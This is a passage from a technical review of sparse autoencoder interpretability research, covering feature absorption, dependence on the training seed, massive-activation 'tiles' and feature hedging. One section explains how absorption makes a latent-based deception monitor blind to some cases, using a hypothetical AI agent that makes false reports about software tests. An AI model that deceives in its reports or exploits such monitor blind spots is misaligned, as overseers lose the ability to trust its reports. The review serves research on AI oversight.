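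Every dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Both trends fit the toy model, since a wider dictionary has more latents for single words, and silencing a latent reduces the training loss more when the sparsity penalty is stronger. The width comparison is imperfect because some of the wider dictionaries were also trained more. Rates varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

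The researchers also trained their own dictionaries on the early layers of two other small models, Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens and one GPU for each. Absorption appeared in the L1 dictionaries for both models and in TopK dictionaries for the Llama model, so it is not unique to JumpReLU or to Google DeepMind's training, although this second test was small.

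The procedure stops working after layer 17 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. At around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where the model gives its answer. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word's position therefore has little effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in those layers, but the procedure cannot confirm it.

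They also expect the rate to be an underestimate. It leaves out partial absorption, because it counts a case only when the main latents do not activate at all. It also omits cases in which two or more latents share the missing direction.

### How much depends on the thresholds

The procedure uses three cut-offs that the researchers chose after looking at examples. They judged that the results would be much the same with cut-offs anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05 for the rise in F1, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine similarity, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect. The examples support this. The split between capital and small "L" raised F1 by about 0.08, while the latents added after it each raised F1 by less than 0.01. On "short", latent 1085's lead was far above 3.0. The researchers also tried comparing the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average one. In layers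 0–3 this gave nearly the same curve, with slightly higher rates.

Small changes to the cut-offs are thus unlikely to make absorption disappear, but a different definition can change its measured size considerably. *SAEBench* adopted a looser version after manual inspection had turned up cases that the original missed. It replaces the ablation with the share of the probe direction that each latent supplies. For an activation *x*, a probe direction *w*, and a latent with activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, that share is

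$$\frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot w)}{x \cdot w}.$$

This takes much less compute and works at every layer, but it no longer provides evidence that the model uses what the latent writes.

The benchmark reports two scores. Full absorption still requires the main latents to be silent, and one other latent must supply at least 40% of the probe direction. The mean score, or absorption fraction, also covers the cases *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes, in which the parent's latent fires more weakly because an absorbing latent is active. It allows up to three absorbing latents, but each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe, compared with 0.025 for full absorption. Either score can therefore be the larger one. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Dalili and Mahdavi measured a mean score of 66% and a full score of 17% on a published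 dictionary for Mistral 7B.

There is also limited information about how noisy absorption scores are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much most SAEBench scores change when researchers rerun the same evaluation with a new random seed. It left out absorption because that score diagnoses one fault and does not measure general quality.

### Beyond spelling

First letters are a convenient test but may be unrepresentative. The nesting is perfect, since every occurrence of "short" begins with S, and a reasonably wide dictionary has many latents for individual words. These conditions are close to those of the toy model in which absorption was complete. A concept such as deception has no fixed list of members, and looser relations produced only partial absorption in the toy experiments. First letters are still the usual test. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example,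 uses the same task and the same 0.03 threshold.

Dalili and Mahdavi provide the most direct check. They applied the benchmark's scoring to ten families of concepts, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, seasons, countries, US cities, languages, numbers, colours, directions and animals. The parent was now a concept such as "month", and its children were members such as "April". For each family, they took natural occurrences from the Pile and trained a probe to recognize the members.

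The table gives their results for layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries with 24,576 latents. Each figure is a percentage averaged over three seeds.

| Dictionary | L0 | First letters, mean | First letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 60 | 11.6 | 22.0 | 49.2 | 27.1 |
| TopK | 120 | 21.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 25.0 |
| TopK | 240 | 23.1 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 20.6 |
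| BatchTopK | 60 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 48.8 | 30.0 |
| BatchTopK | 120 | 25.3 | 21.4 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| BatchTopK | 240 | 32.4 | 28.1 | 65.9 | 27.2 |

Full absorption is about as common for the families as for first letters, and the mean score is at least twice as high, so on these figures spelling does not exaggerate the problem. But the family results are noisy. The mean score for TopK at an L0 of 120 has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across seeds, so small differences between rows are not informative.

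The high mean scores may also have a second cause. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some concepts occupy several dimensions rather than one direction. In Mistral 7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. An ordinary dictionary needs several latents to cover a ring, each for a part of it. The absorption score would then be above zero even if the model had never had a single "month" direction for other latents to absorb. In line with this, a design in which one unit spans six directions reduced the mean family score to 23.9% at an L0 of 120, although its reconstructions were worse. Under either explanation, the missed cases are a problem for someone who wants a latent that fires on every month.

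The same experiments cast doubt on the trends from Gemma Scope, where absorption became less common as L0 rose. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, both first-letter scores for BatchTopK rose with L0, while the two scores for TopK moved in opposite directions. Absorption didn't change consistently with width either. As the dictionaries grew from 12,288 to 49,152 latents, full first-letter absorption rose from 17.0% to 25.5% for TopK at an L0 of 60 but fell from 28.8% to 16.7% for BatchTopK at an L0 of 120.

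The two studies differ in model, layer, type of dictionary and scoring method, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible. Neither study found a setting that avoids the fault. Full first-letter absorption in Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries ranged from 11% to 34% across three widths and three L0 values.

### Three meanings of absorption

Some apparent disagreements come from the word itself. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, distinguish three questions that researchers have discussed under the name of absorption:

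- **Subset skipping:** does a latent fire on all the members of its concept, or does it skip some? This is what Chanin and colleagues measured.
- **Per-sample firing:** do the latents for specific concepts fire on a given input that contains them?
- **Structure:** does the dictionary contain a latent aligned with the parent at all?

*HiPACE* is mainly about structure, and it describes nearly the reverse of the process in the "short" example. A dictionary could have either one latent for fruit or separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. The paper's theory gives the conditions under which training favors the single fruit latent, so that the general concept absorbs the specific ones.

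The derivation is short. Let each child have the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where *v* is the shared parent direction, $r_i$ is a perpendicular direction of length 1 that belongs to that child alone, and α sets how distinctive the children are. If *k* children are active and each active latent costs λ, coding every child separately costs λ*k* and leaves no error. Using only the parent costs λ for the single latent plus an error of α²*k*. The parent alone is cheaper when

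$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With α = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.50 for two active children and about 0.33 for four. With one active child there is no threshold, because using the child's own latent adds λ to the loss, while using the parent's adds λ + α². The spelling task has only one active child per token, since each token is a single word. The theory therefore does not predict the gap at "short", and evidence for one kind of absorption is not evidence for the other.

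The evidence for the theory is mixed. A direct comparison of costs on artificial data matched the formula in all 30 settings, but this mostly checks the algebra. Trained TopK dictionaries came close to the predicted transition in 12 of 16 settings. The researchers then ran a preregistered test on EleutherAI's dictionaries for Pythia 160M, which failed. They had predicted a correlation of −0.6 or below between the threshold and their measure of absorption, but found +0.41, which they traced largely to differences in family size.

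They then developed a measure that compares how closely the decoder directions match the parent and the children. After fixing its details on one set of word families, they tested it on another and found correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. This is reasonable evidence that the dictionaries reflect the hierarchy, since random groupings of words did not reproduce these correlations. But the researchers chose the measure after the first one had failed, used a different version at each layer, and tested only one small model. Their result also does not show how often a latent skips cases.

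### What it means for a safety detector

A simple monitor for deception would read one latent and raise an alarm whenever it fired. In the toy model, the parent's latent fired only when the parent was present, so an alarm was good evidence of the parent. But absorption also kept the latent from firing in some cases where the parent was present, which made the lack of an alarm much weaker evidence that the parent was absent. Using such a monitor to rule out a behaviour would mean relying on that weaker evidence.

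The misses are also concentrated in particular kinds of cases, which makes them easy to overlook. *SAEBench* gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with "S" and fails on an arbitrary 5%. Suppose a deception latent has the same recall, and the 5% it misses are all false reports about software tests, because a latent for test reports has absorbed them. A monitor using the deception latent would catch about 95% of the cases in a broad sample of deceptive text, but it would fail on an AI agent whose main chance to deceive is in its test reports. Averaging over many tokens or conversations would not help, because the monitor would miss false test reports every time.

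Partial absorption can also make a monitor miss cases. An operator would probably set the alarm threshold above zero to avoid false alarms. In the toy model with varying strengths, the parent's latent fired at about a fifth of its usual level when the child was present, so a threshold at half the usual level would have missed those cases.

A user could find the gaps by testing the latent on labelled examples, as Chanin and colleagues did. But they tested first letters, which can be labelled for every word from its spelling, and no comparably complete list of deceptive statements exists.

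The toy model suggests a partial workaround. Absorption makes the parent latent's encoder miss cases, but its decoder direction remains correct. The dot product of the activation with that direction is 1 whether or not the child is present, so a monitor could use this value instead of checking whether the latent fires. In a real model, other features overlap with any one direction, so the operator would need labelled examples to choose a cut-off. With enough labelled examples, the operator could train a linear probe instead.

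Absorption also matters when people try to change a model's behaviour by editing its latents. In a separate experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B name the wrong first letter of a word. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and raised the latent for another letter to its usual level. In the best dictionaries, at layers 7–9, this often worked, but some words changed completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, because an absorbing latent would keep supplying the original letter, but the researchers did not test whether it was the cause. If it was, switching off a deception latent could leave untouched the forms of deception that other latents had absorbed.

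## Seed dependence: retraining yields different latents

Researchers can detect absorption by studying one dictionary, but to detect seed dependence they have to train the dictionary again with a different seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. If a language model had a single correct list of features and sparse autoencoders could find it, a new seed should change little except the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI tested this and found that most latents in one run had no close counterpart in the next.

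### Matching two dictionaries

Their main experiment used TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents for the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. The runs differed only in their starting weights.

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore had to pair the latents before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Matching the closest pair first can give a much lower total. Suppose latent A1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1 and B2, while A2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Matching A1 with B1 first leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65.

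They measured similarity by the cosine between two latents' weights. Each latent has both encoder weights and a decoder direction, so they computed one pairing from the encoders and another from the decoders. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. That threshold corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would typically produce. In 768 dimensions, the size of these vectors, even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

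By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. The cosine similarities fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor matches, so the exact cut-off matters less. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run, even when several latents shared the same neighbour, barely changed the figure.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries in total and compared all 36 pairs. The share of latents with no counterpart in any other run fell slowly as runs were added, and with all nine it still averaged about 35%. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would never recur, although nine runs are not many to extrapolate from. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries had 131,000 latents, two runs shared only 30% of their latents.

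### What raises and lowers the overlap

On Pythia, the overlap fell as dictionaries became wider and as *k*, the number of latents active on each token, increased. The overlap rose with longer training. It was similar across the middle layers and lower in the earlier layers and the last layer. On GPT-2, dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity.

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the training loss's many local optima (solutions that no small change to the weights can improve). Different starting points lead to different optima. They suggest TopK may add to the problem because its cut-off is discontinuous, so a tiny change in an activation can replace one active latent with another.

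Wider dictionaries agree less across seeds. This is evidence against the conjecture that a large enough dictionary would recover a model's "true features", because agreement should then increase with width. The effect of *k* makes absorption an unlikely main cause of the disagreement, since absorption in Gemma Scope became rarer as L0 rose.

An earlier EleutherAI blog post reported a higher overlap, 53% of latents shared between two runs, with the same model, layer, width, training length and cut-off. Paulo and Belrose already gave 42% in their January 2025 preprint, and neither document explains the change. The most likely reason is that the post counted matches more loosely. Its rule is worded less strictly, and its charts use the average of a latent's encoder and decoder cosines. A latent with cosines of 0.8 and 0.62 would pass on the average but fail the paper's rule. A looser count would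 also explain why the post found only 35% of latents unique to one run after three runs, while the paper reached that level only after nine.

### Why Gemma Scope could not reveal it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all of Gemma Scope was trained with the same seed, so comparisons within the suite cannot isolate the seed's effect.

The shared seed also casts doubt on an outside study. In *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers, with positive results. But dictionaries of the same shape and seed would normally start with the same weights, so latent 5 in one layer and latent 5 in the next would start out pointing the same way. The two dictionaries also train on similar activations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Some latents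 may therefore match because they started with the same weights. Paulo and Belrose think the results probably depend on the shared seed. Repeating the match with dictionaries that start from different seeds would test this.

### What the unmatched latents respond to

Paulo and Belrose used automated explanations to check whether unmatched latents were failures of training that a user could ignore. Latents that appeared in more runs tended to have higher-scoring explanations, but many that appeared in only one run also had good explanations. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague explanation about single characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses latents that a researcher would have found meaningful.

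Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the unmatched latents on a much larger scale. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a *k* of 64. As in the EleutherAI experiment, only the starting weights differed. For each latent *i* in one dictionary, they estimated the probability that it reappears:

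$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs containing a latent } j \text{ with } \cos(d_i, d_j) \ge 0.7}{95}$$

They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. The average probability that a latent reappeared in another run was about 0.75, so two of these dictionaries would share about three quarters of their latents.

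The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also responded more often to spelling than to meaning. Typical explanations were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" for an unstable latent and "the phrase 'so as to'" and similar constructions for a stable one. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

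Gerasimov and colleagues then compared how much stable and unstable latents matter by setting some of each to zero and passing the reconstruction back to the model. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are less active. Judging by the firing rates, the unstable group still fired more often in total, but removing it did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

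They also repeated the training on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Most of the stable latents disappeared, but latents from the random model could still earn high scores for their automated explanations. This is perhaps the study's most useful result for someone who has only one dictionary and good explanations of its latents. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones, so a convincing explanation is some evidence that a latent would survive retraining, but not enough to establish it.

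The type of dictionary made a large difference, as the table shows for GPT-2.

| Dictionary | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

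The L1 dictionary was the most stable, but it reconstructed activations least accurately. At the highest L0 values, JumpReLU matched the accuracy of TopK with about a third as many unstable latents. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so its dictionaries may depend less on the seed than TopK ones. However, many of them are far wider than the ones tested, and greater width lowered the overlap between seeds on Pythia.

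When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### The space that unstable latents share

A latent can fail to reappear after retraining either because the new dictionary has nothing in that part of activation space or because it covers the same part with different directions. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane are enough to locate every point in it, so two dictionaries could use different directions for the same plane and describe it equally well.

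Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The dictionaries recovered the 80 generic features in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25, so crowding features into a plane is enough to cause seed dependence.

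In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the unstable latents as a group effectively occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable group in one run accounted for the unstable latents in other runs almost as well as for those in the same run. Retraining therefore rarely reproduced individual unstable latents, but the new ones occupied much the same region.

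The GPT-2 case is less clear than the artificial one. GPT-2 activations have 768 dimensions, so 59–65% is still about 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance, so the recurrence of the leading directions is better evidence than the recurrence of the whole subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their experiments support one possible mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable latent.

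To build a more stable dictionary, they also pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that had reappeared most often. After only about 2 million tokens of further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Its average explanation score on the SAEBench tests rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its scores fell slightly on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts. A dictionary made from the latents that had reappeared least often did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same training.

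Pooling requires several training runs, although a modest number was enough. Some of the chosen latents became less reproducible during the final training. This suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction, so training tends to bring them back even when a researcher starts without them.

### The most important latents can be the least reproducible

Researchers who want to trace a behaviour often rank latents by importance, measured by how much setting a latent to zero damages the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the top-ranked latents were less reproducible than others. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in a GPT-2 dictionary had no match in a separate training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

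They traced this to massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few entries of the activation vector, on a few tokens. These values help the model direct attention that isn't needed elsewhere to particular tokens. They are so large that, in the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, 70–99.9% of the variation in activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

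The direction itself is well defined, but TopK training does not determine how to build it. Let *v* be the PC1 direction and *u* any direction perpendicular to it. To rebuild a signal of strength *a* along *v*, a dictionary can use one latent that points along *v*. It can also use two that point to either side of it:

$$d_{+} = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u.$$

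If both latents fire at $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the *u* parts cancel and the sum is exactly *av*. Another run's latents may have, in place of *u*, a direction *u′* perpendicular to both *u* and *v*. Their cosine with the first run's latents is then only $\cos^2\theta$. At θ = 60°, each latent fires at strength *a*, and the cosine between latents from the two runs is 0.25, far below the cut-off of 0.7.

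The same arithmetic explains why such latents look important. Removing one of the pair leaves the other's *u* part uncancelled. At θ = 60° the squared error is then *a*², three quarters of which lies along *u*, perpendicular to PC1. *a* is very large, so the damage is too. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models, where removing only the part of each top latent perpendicular to PC1 reproduced 88–100% of the harm from removing the whole latent.

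They call the latents that jointly build PC1 "tiles". Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents that ever fire. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred in another run.

To fix this, they bypass PC1 by subtracting that component from every activation, training the dictionary on what remains, and adding the component back to the reconstruction. This raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2, and to between 73% and 99.5% across all the affected models. For an existing dictionary, leaving latents that partly align with PC1 out of the ranking raised the GPT-2 figure to 77.5% without retraining. A small L1 penalty also worked. In the example above, the pair's activations add up to 2*a*, while a single latent along *v* has an activation of only *a*, so the penalty favours the single latent.

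However, bypassing PC1 repairs only the top of the importance ranking and does not reduce ordinary seed dependence. In GPT-2, 46.6% of all latents recurred before the bypass and 44.3% after it. In the other models, the share stayed between 45% and 68%.

The finding also depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activation with other positive values it takes elsewhere, instead of with zero, 83% of the top 50 latents in GPT-2 recurred even without the remedy. Only 27.5% did in Pythia 1.4B, so using zero does not fully explain the problem. Some models do not have the problem. In the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, 87% and 92% of the top latents recurred from the start, which is somewhat reassuring for users of Gemma Scope.

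Massive activations can also make a dictionary look more accurate than it is. A dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the first principal component (PC1). Among published suites, the share of variation missed was typically 2.1 times as high outside PC1 as overall in Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02–1.05 times as high in the first Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. In Qwen-Scope the ratio was nearly 99, but it falls to about 1.03 if the test leaves out extreme activations, as the Qwen Team did in training.

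### Whether the two findings conflict

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents matter little, but Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents are unstable. Both studied GPT-2 using TopK dictionaries with a *k* of 64, so their findings seem to contradict each other.

The results differ largely because Gerasimov and colleagues measured an average effect by removing random groups of unstable latents, while Delisle and Tan looked at an extreme, the top 50 latents in a ranking. Over all latents, Delisle and Tan found that more important ones were slightly more reproducible in every model, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. This weak relationship agrees with the earlier study.

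Averaging may not explain all of it. Delisle and Tan typically found about 65 tiles in a GPT-2 dictionary, and doubling the width did not change the number. If Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries contained as many, tiles would make up about 4% of their roughly 1,600 unstable latents, and a random group of 400 would include about 16. Removing 16 tiles should have done visible harm, so their dictionaries probably had fewer or weaker ones, possibly because they rescaled the activations before training. In a published GPT-2 dictionary from OpenAI, rescaling each token's activation almost eliminated PC1's effect on the accuracy score. Repeating the removal test on dictionaries trained with and without PC1 would settle the question.

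The two studies agree on why latents depend on the seed. Tiles are an extreme case of what Gerasimov and colleagues describe, since the model fixes the direction to rebuild but each run learns its own latents to rebuild it. Delisle and Tan also compared the spaces spanned by a broader group of latents related to PC1. On a scale where 1 means identical, two runs of GPT-2 scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 expected for unrelated spaces of the same size. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.60 and 0.31. The spaces are more similar across runs than chance would predict, but far from identical.

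### Recognizing unstable latents from one run

Most published suites come with one seed, and few users can train 95 more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict from a single run which latents would recur in others. They trained TopK dictionaries for Pythia 70M from three seeds and labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. They then trained a simple classifier to predict stability from six quantities measurable in a single dictionary, such as how often and how strongly a latent fires.

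Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, at 82%. Crowding is the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur, which surprised the researchers because they had expected a crowded region to leave more freedom in the choice of directions.

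A latent in a crowded region might match more easily simply because more candidates are nearby. To rule this out, Lim and colleagues compared the tokens on which matched latents fire. The median correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, while for the second-closest candidate it was at most 0.03. They take this as evidence against matches being arbitrary members of a shared subspace. It is good evidence that the matched latents are counterparts, but Gerasimov and colleagues proposed shared subspaces mainly to explain the latents that do not match, which this test does not cover.

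The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled its inputs to suit that model, and then it ranked 77% of pairs correctly. Lim and colleagues have not tested it on JumpReLU dictionaries, so it is unknown whether it would work on Gemma Scope. It also cannot make up for a poor choice of *k*. At a *k* of 256, only 3.4% of all latents were stable, and only about 16% of those that fired at all.

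### When two latents count as the same

All these studies use a cosine of 0.7 between weights, but they apply it differently and to different dictionaries. The table shows how much their main results vary.

| Study | Model and site | Width | Rule | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 30% |
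| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder only | 75% |
| Delisle and Tan | GPT-2, residual stream | 3,072 | Decoder only | 47% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Decoder only, in both other runs | 64% |

The two GPT-2 rows use nearly the same rule, but the narrower dictionary has the lower share, although wider dictionaries usually do. The amount of training data may explain this, since Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens, while Delisle and Tan reused 5 million. The order of the data is a less likely cause. Delisle and Tan normally changed it between runs, but the share was still about 46% when they kept it fixed. No single percentage describes how much sparse autoencoders in general depend on the seed.

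Comparing weights is only one way to decide whether two latents are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish the direction a latent writes, the inputs on which it fires, and its effect on the model's output. They prove that, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, two latents can have identical directions and never fire on the same input, or perpendicular directions and always fire together.

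One-to-one matching handles feature splitting particularly badly. Suppose one run has a single latent for a concept, and another run has three latents with the same direction, each covering a third of the single latent's activity. A one-to-one rule pairs the single latent with one of the three and counts the other two as unmatched, although nothing is missing. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move quantities from one set of places to another. Each latent has a weight equal to its average squared activation, and the method may divide that weight among several partners. Here it would assign a third of the single latent's weight to each of the three. A score of this kind would distinguish a missing concept from one that is split differently, whereas the percentages in the table do not.

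### Dictionaries of different widths

Changing a dictionary's width also changes its latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the width to test whether dictionaries find what they call canonical units. Such a set would be unique, complete, and atomic, meaning no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

Stitching tests a dictionary's completeness by copying a latent into it from a wider dictionary and checking whether the error falls. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask first tried this on two GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. They sorted the wider one's latents into two groups, using a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7.

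- **No close counterpart:** 657 latents. When the researchers added these one at a time, 628 reduced the error. Adding all of them reduced it by almost 10%.
- **A close counterpart:** 879 latents. Of these, 598 increased the error, because the narrow dictionary already represented the same information and now counted it twice.

One latent without a counterpart fires on "make sure". Its nearest match in the narrow dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". The narrow dictionary left out some information altogether, so it was not just a coarser summary of the wide one. Leask and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-2 dictionaries of up to 12,288 latents. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they lowered the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.4, which shows that 0.7 is not a fixed threshold.

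Besides adding missing units, wider dictionaries contained some latents that each resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary. These fit the interpretation that split latents are composites, like the one for French legal text. In Leask and colleagues' example, a dictionary with latents for three colours and three shapes needs two of them to represent a blue square, while a wider one with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. The "blue square" latent adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

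To look for such combinations, they trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which resembled latents in a narrower dictionary. This shows that the Einstein direction is close to a sum of simpler directions, but the model could still have a feature for Einstein that lies near related concepts and is used as a unit.

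The width results are especially informative because they do not depend on an unstable training method. Earlier studies of GPT-2, including this one, found that L1 dictionaries trained from different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. Latents can therefore be highly reproducible across seeds at one width and still change when the width changes.

### Whether there is one list to find

Paulo and Belrose conclude that sparse autoencoders do not uncover a universal set of features. They view a dictionary as one useful way of dividing activation space into categories, which could be divided further. Gerasimov and colleagues' results allow the less sweeping conclusion that the model determines certain subspaces but the axes within them vary between dictionaries, so the features would be unique only up to a choice of basis.

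The second view explains tiles well, and it fits concepts that occupy several dimensions, such as the ring of months in Mistral 7B. But it is informative only when applied to small subspaces, because a dictionary with 16,384 latents spans all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, so any two such dictionaries automatically agree on the whole space. Tiles are the clearest example of a free choice of axes, but they make up only about 1% of latents. For the many other latents that fail to recur, the evidence comes from a region of several hundred dimensions. A choice of axes also can't explain why a narrow dictionary lacks the information in "make sure".

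The stable latents are evidence against the view that there is no list at all. About half of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries recurred in nearly every one of 96 runs, and hardly any did so when the model had random weights. This would be very surprising if dictionaries divided the space arbitrarily, so something in the trained model must influence which latents they learn. But a latent that recurs is not necessarily a true feature, because every run has the same training objective and could produce the same error. Absorption, for instance, appeared in every dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested, and training could produce the same "blue square" latent each time.

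The evidence best supports the view that the model and the training method together determine a core of latents, that the choice of axes is free in some regions, and that the rest is unexplained. The model may still have a complete list of features, which current training could be missing because the loss has many local optima. But none of these studies recovered such a list from a language model.

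Seed dependence weakens any safety argument that relies on searching a dictionary and finding nothing. In the nine Pythia runs, about a third of the latents in a given run appeared in none of the others, and many of them had clear explanations. If one had been a latent for deception, a researcher using any other run would have missed it. Training more runs would reduce this risk, but only slowly. When latents from different runs span the same subspace and differ only in their axes, a researcher could instead monitor or remove the whole subspace.

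## Hedging: latents that blend correlated features

A latent can reappear in every training run and still point partly in the wrong direction. This happens when a dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own. If a feature without its own latent tends to occur with a feature that has one, training mixes some of the missing feature into the other feature's latent. In *Feature Hedging*, David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso call this hedging. They expect it in nearly every language model dictionary, because even extremely wide dictionaries seem to miss features, and few concepts occur independently of all others.

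### Two features and one latent

The simplest case has two features and a dictionary with a single latent. In the researchers' artificial data, the features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, each with a strength of 1 when present. Feature $f_1$ is present on 25% of inputs. The researchers varied how often $f_2$ appeared with $f_1$ and checked whether the latent represented $f_1$ alone.

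| Relation | $f_2$ when $f_1$ is present | $f_2$ when $f_1$ is absent | Mixed into the latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 20% | Never | Some of $f_2$ | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Some of $f_2$ | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | A negative amount of $f_2$ | No |

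The pattern arises because the guess that minimizes squared error is the average. When $f_1$ is absent, the latent is normally off, and only the decoder's bias (a constant added to every reconstruction) can approximate $f_2$. When $f_1$ is present, the latent can adjust that guess. If $f_2$ is equally likely whether or not $f_1$ is present, no adjustment is needed. In this independent case, the latent matched $f_1$ exactly, and the bias pointed along $f_2$ with a length of 0.2, the average amount of $f_2$. Otherwise, the latent can reduce the error by adjusting the guess upward if $f_2$ is more common alongside $f_1$, or downward if it is less common.

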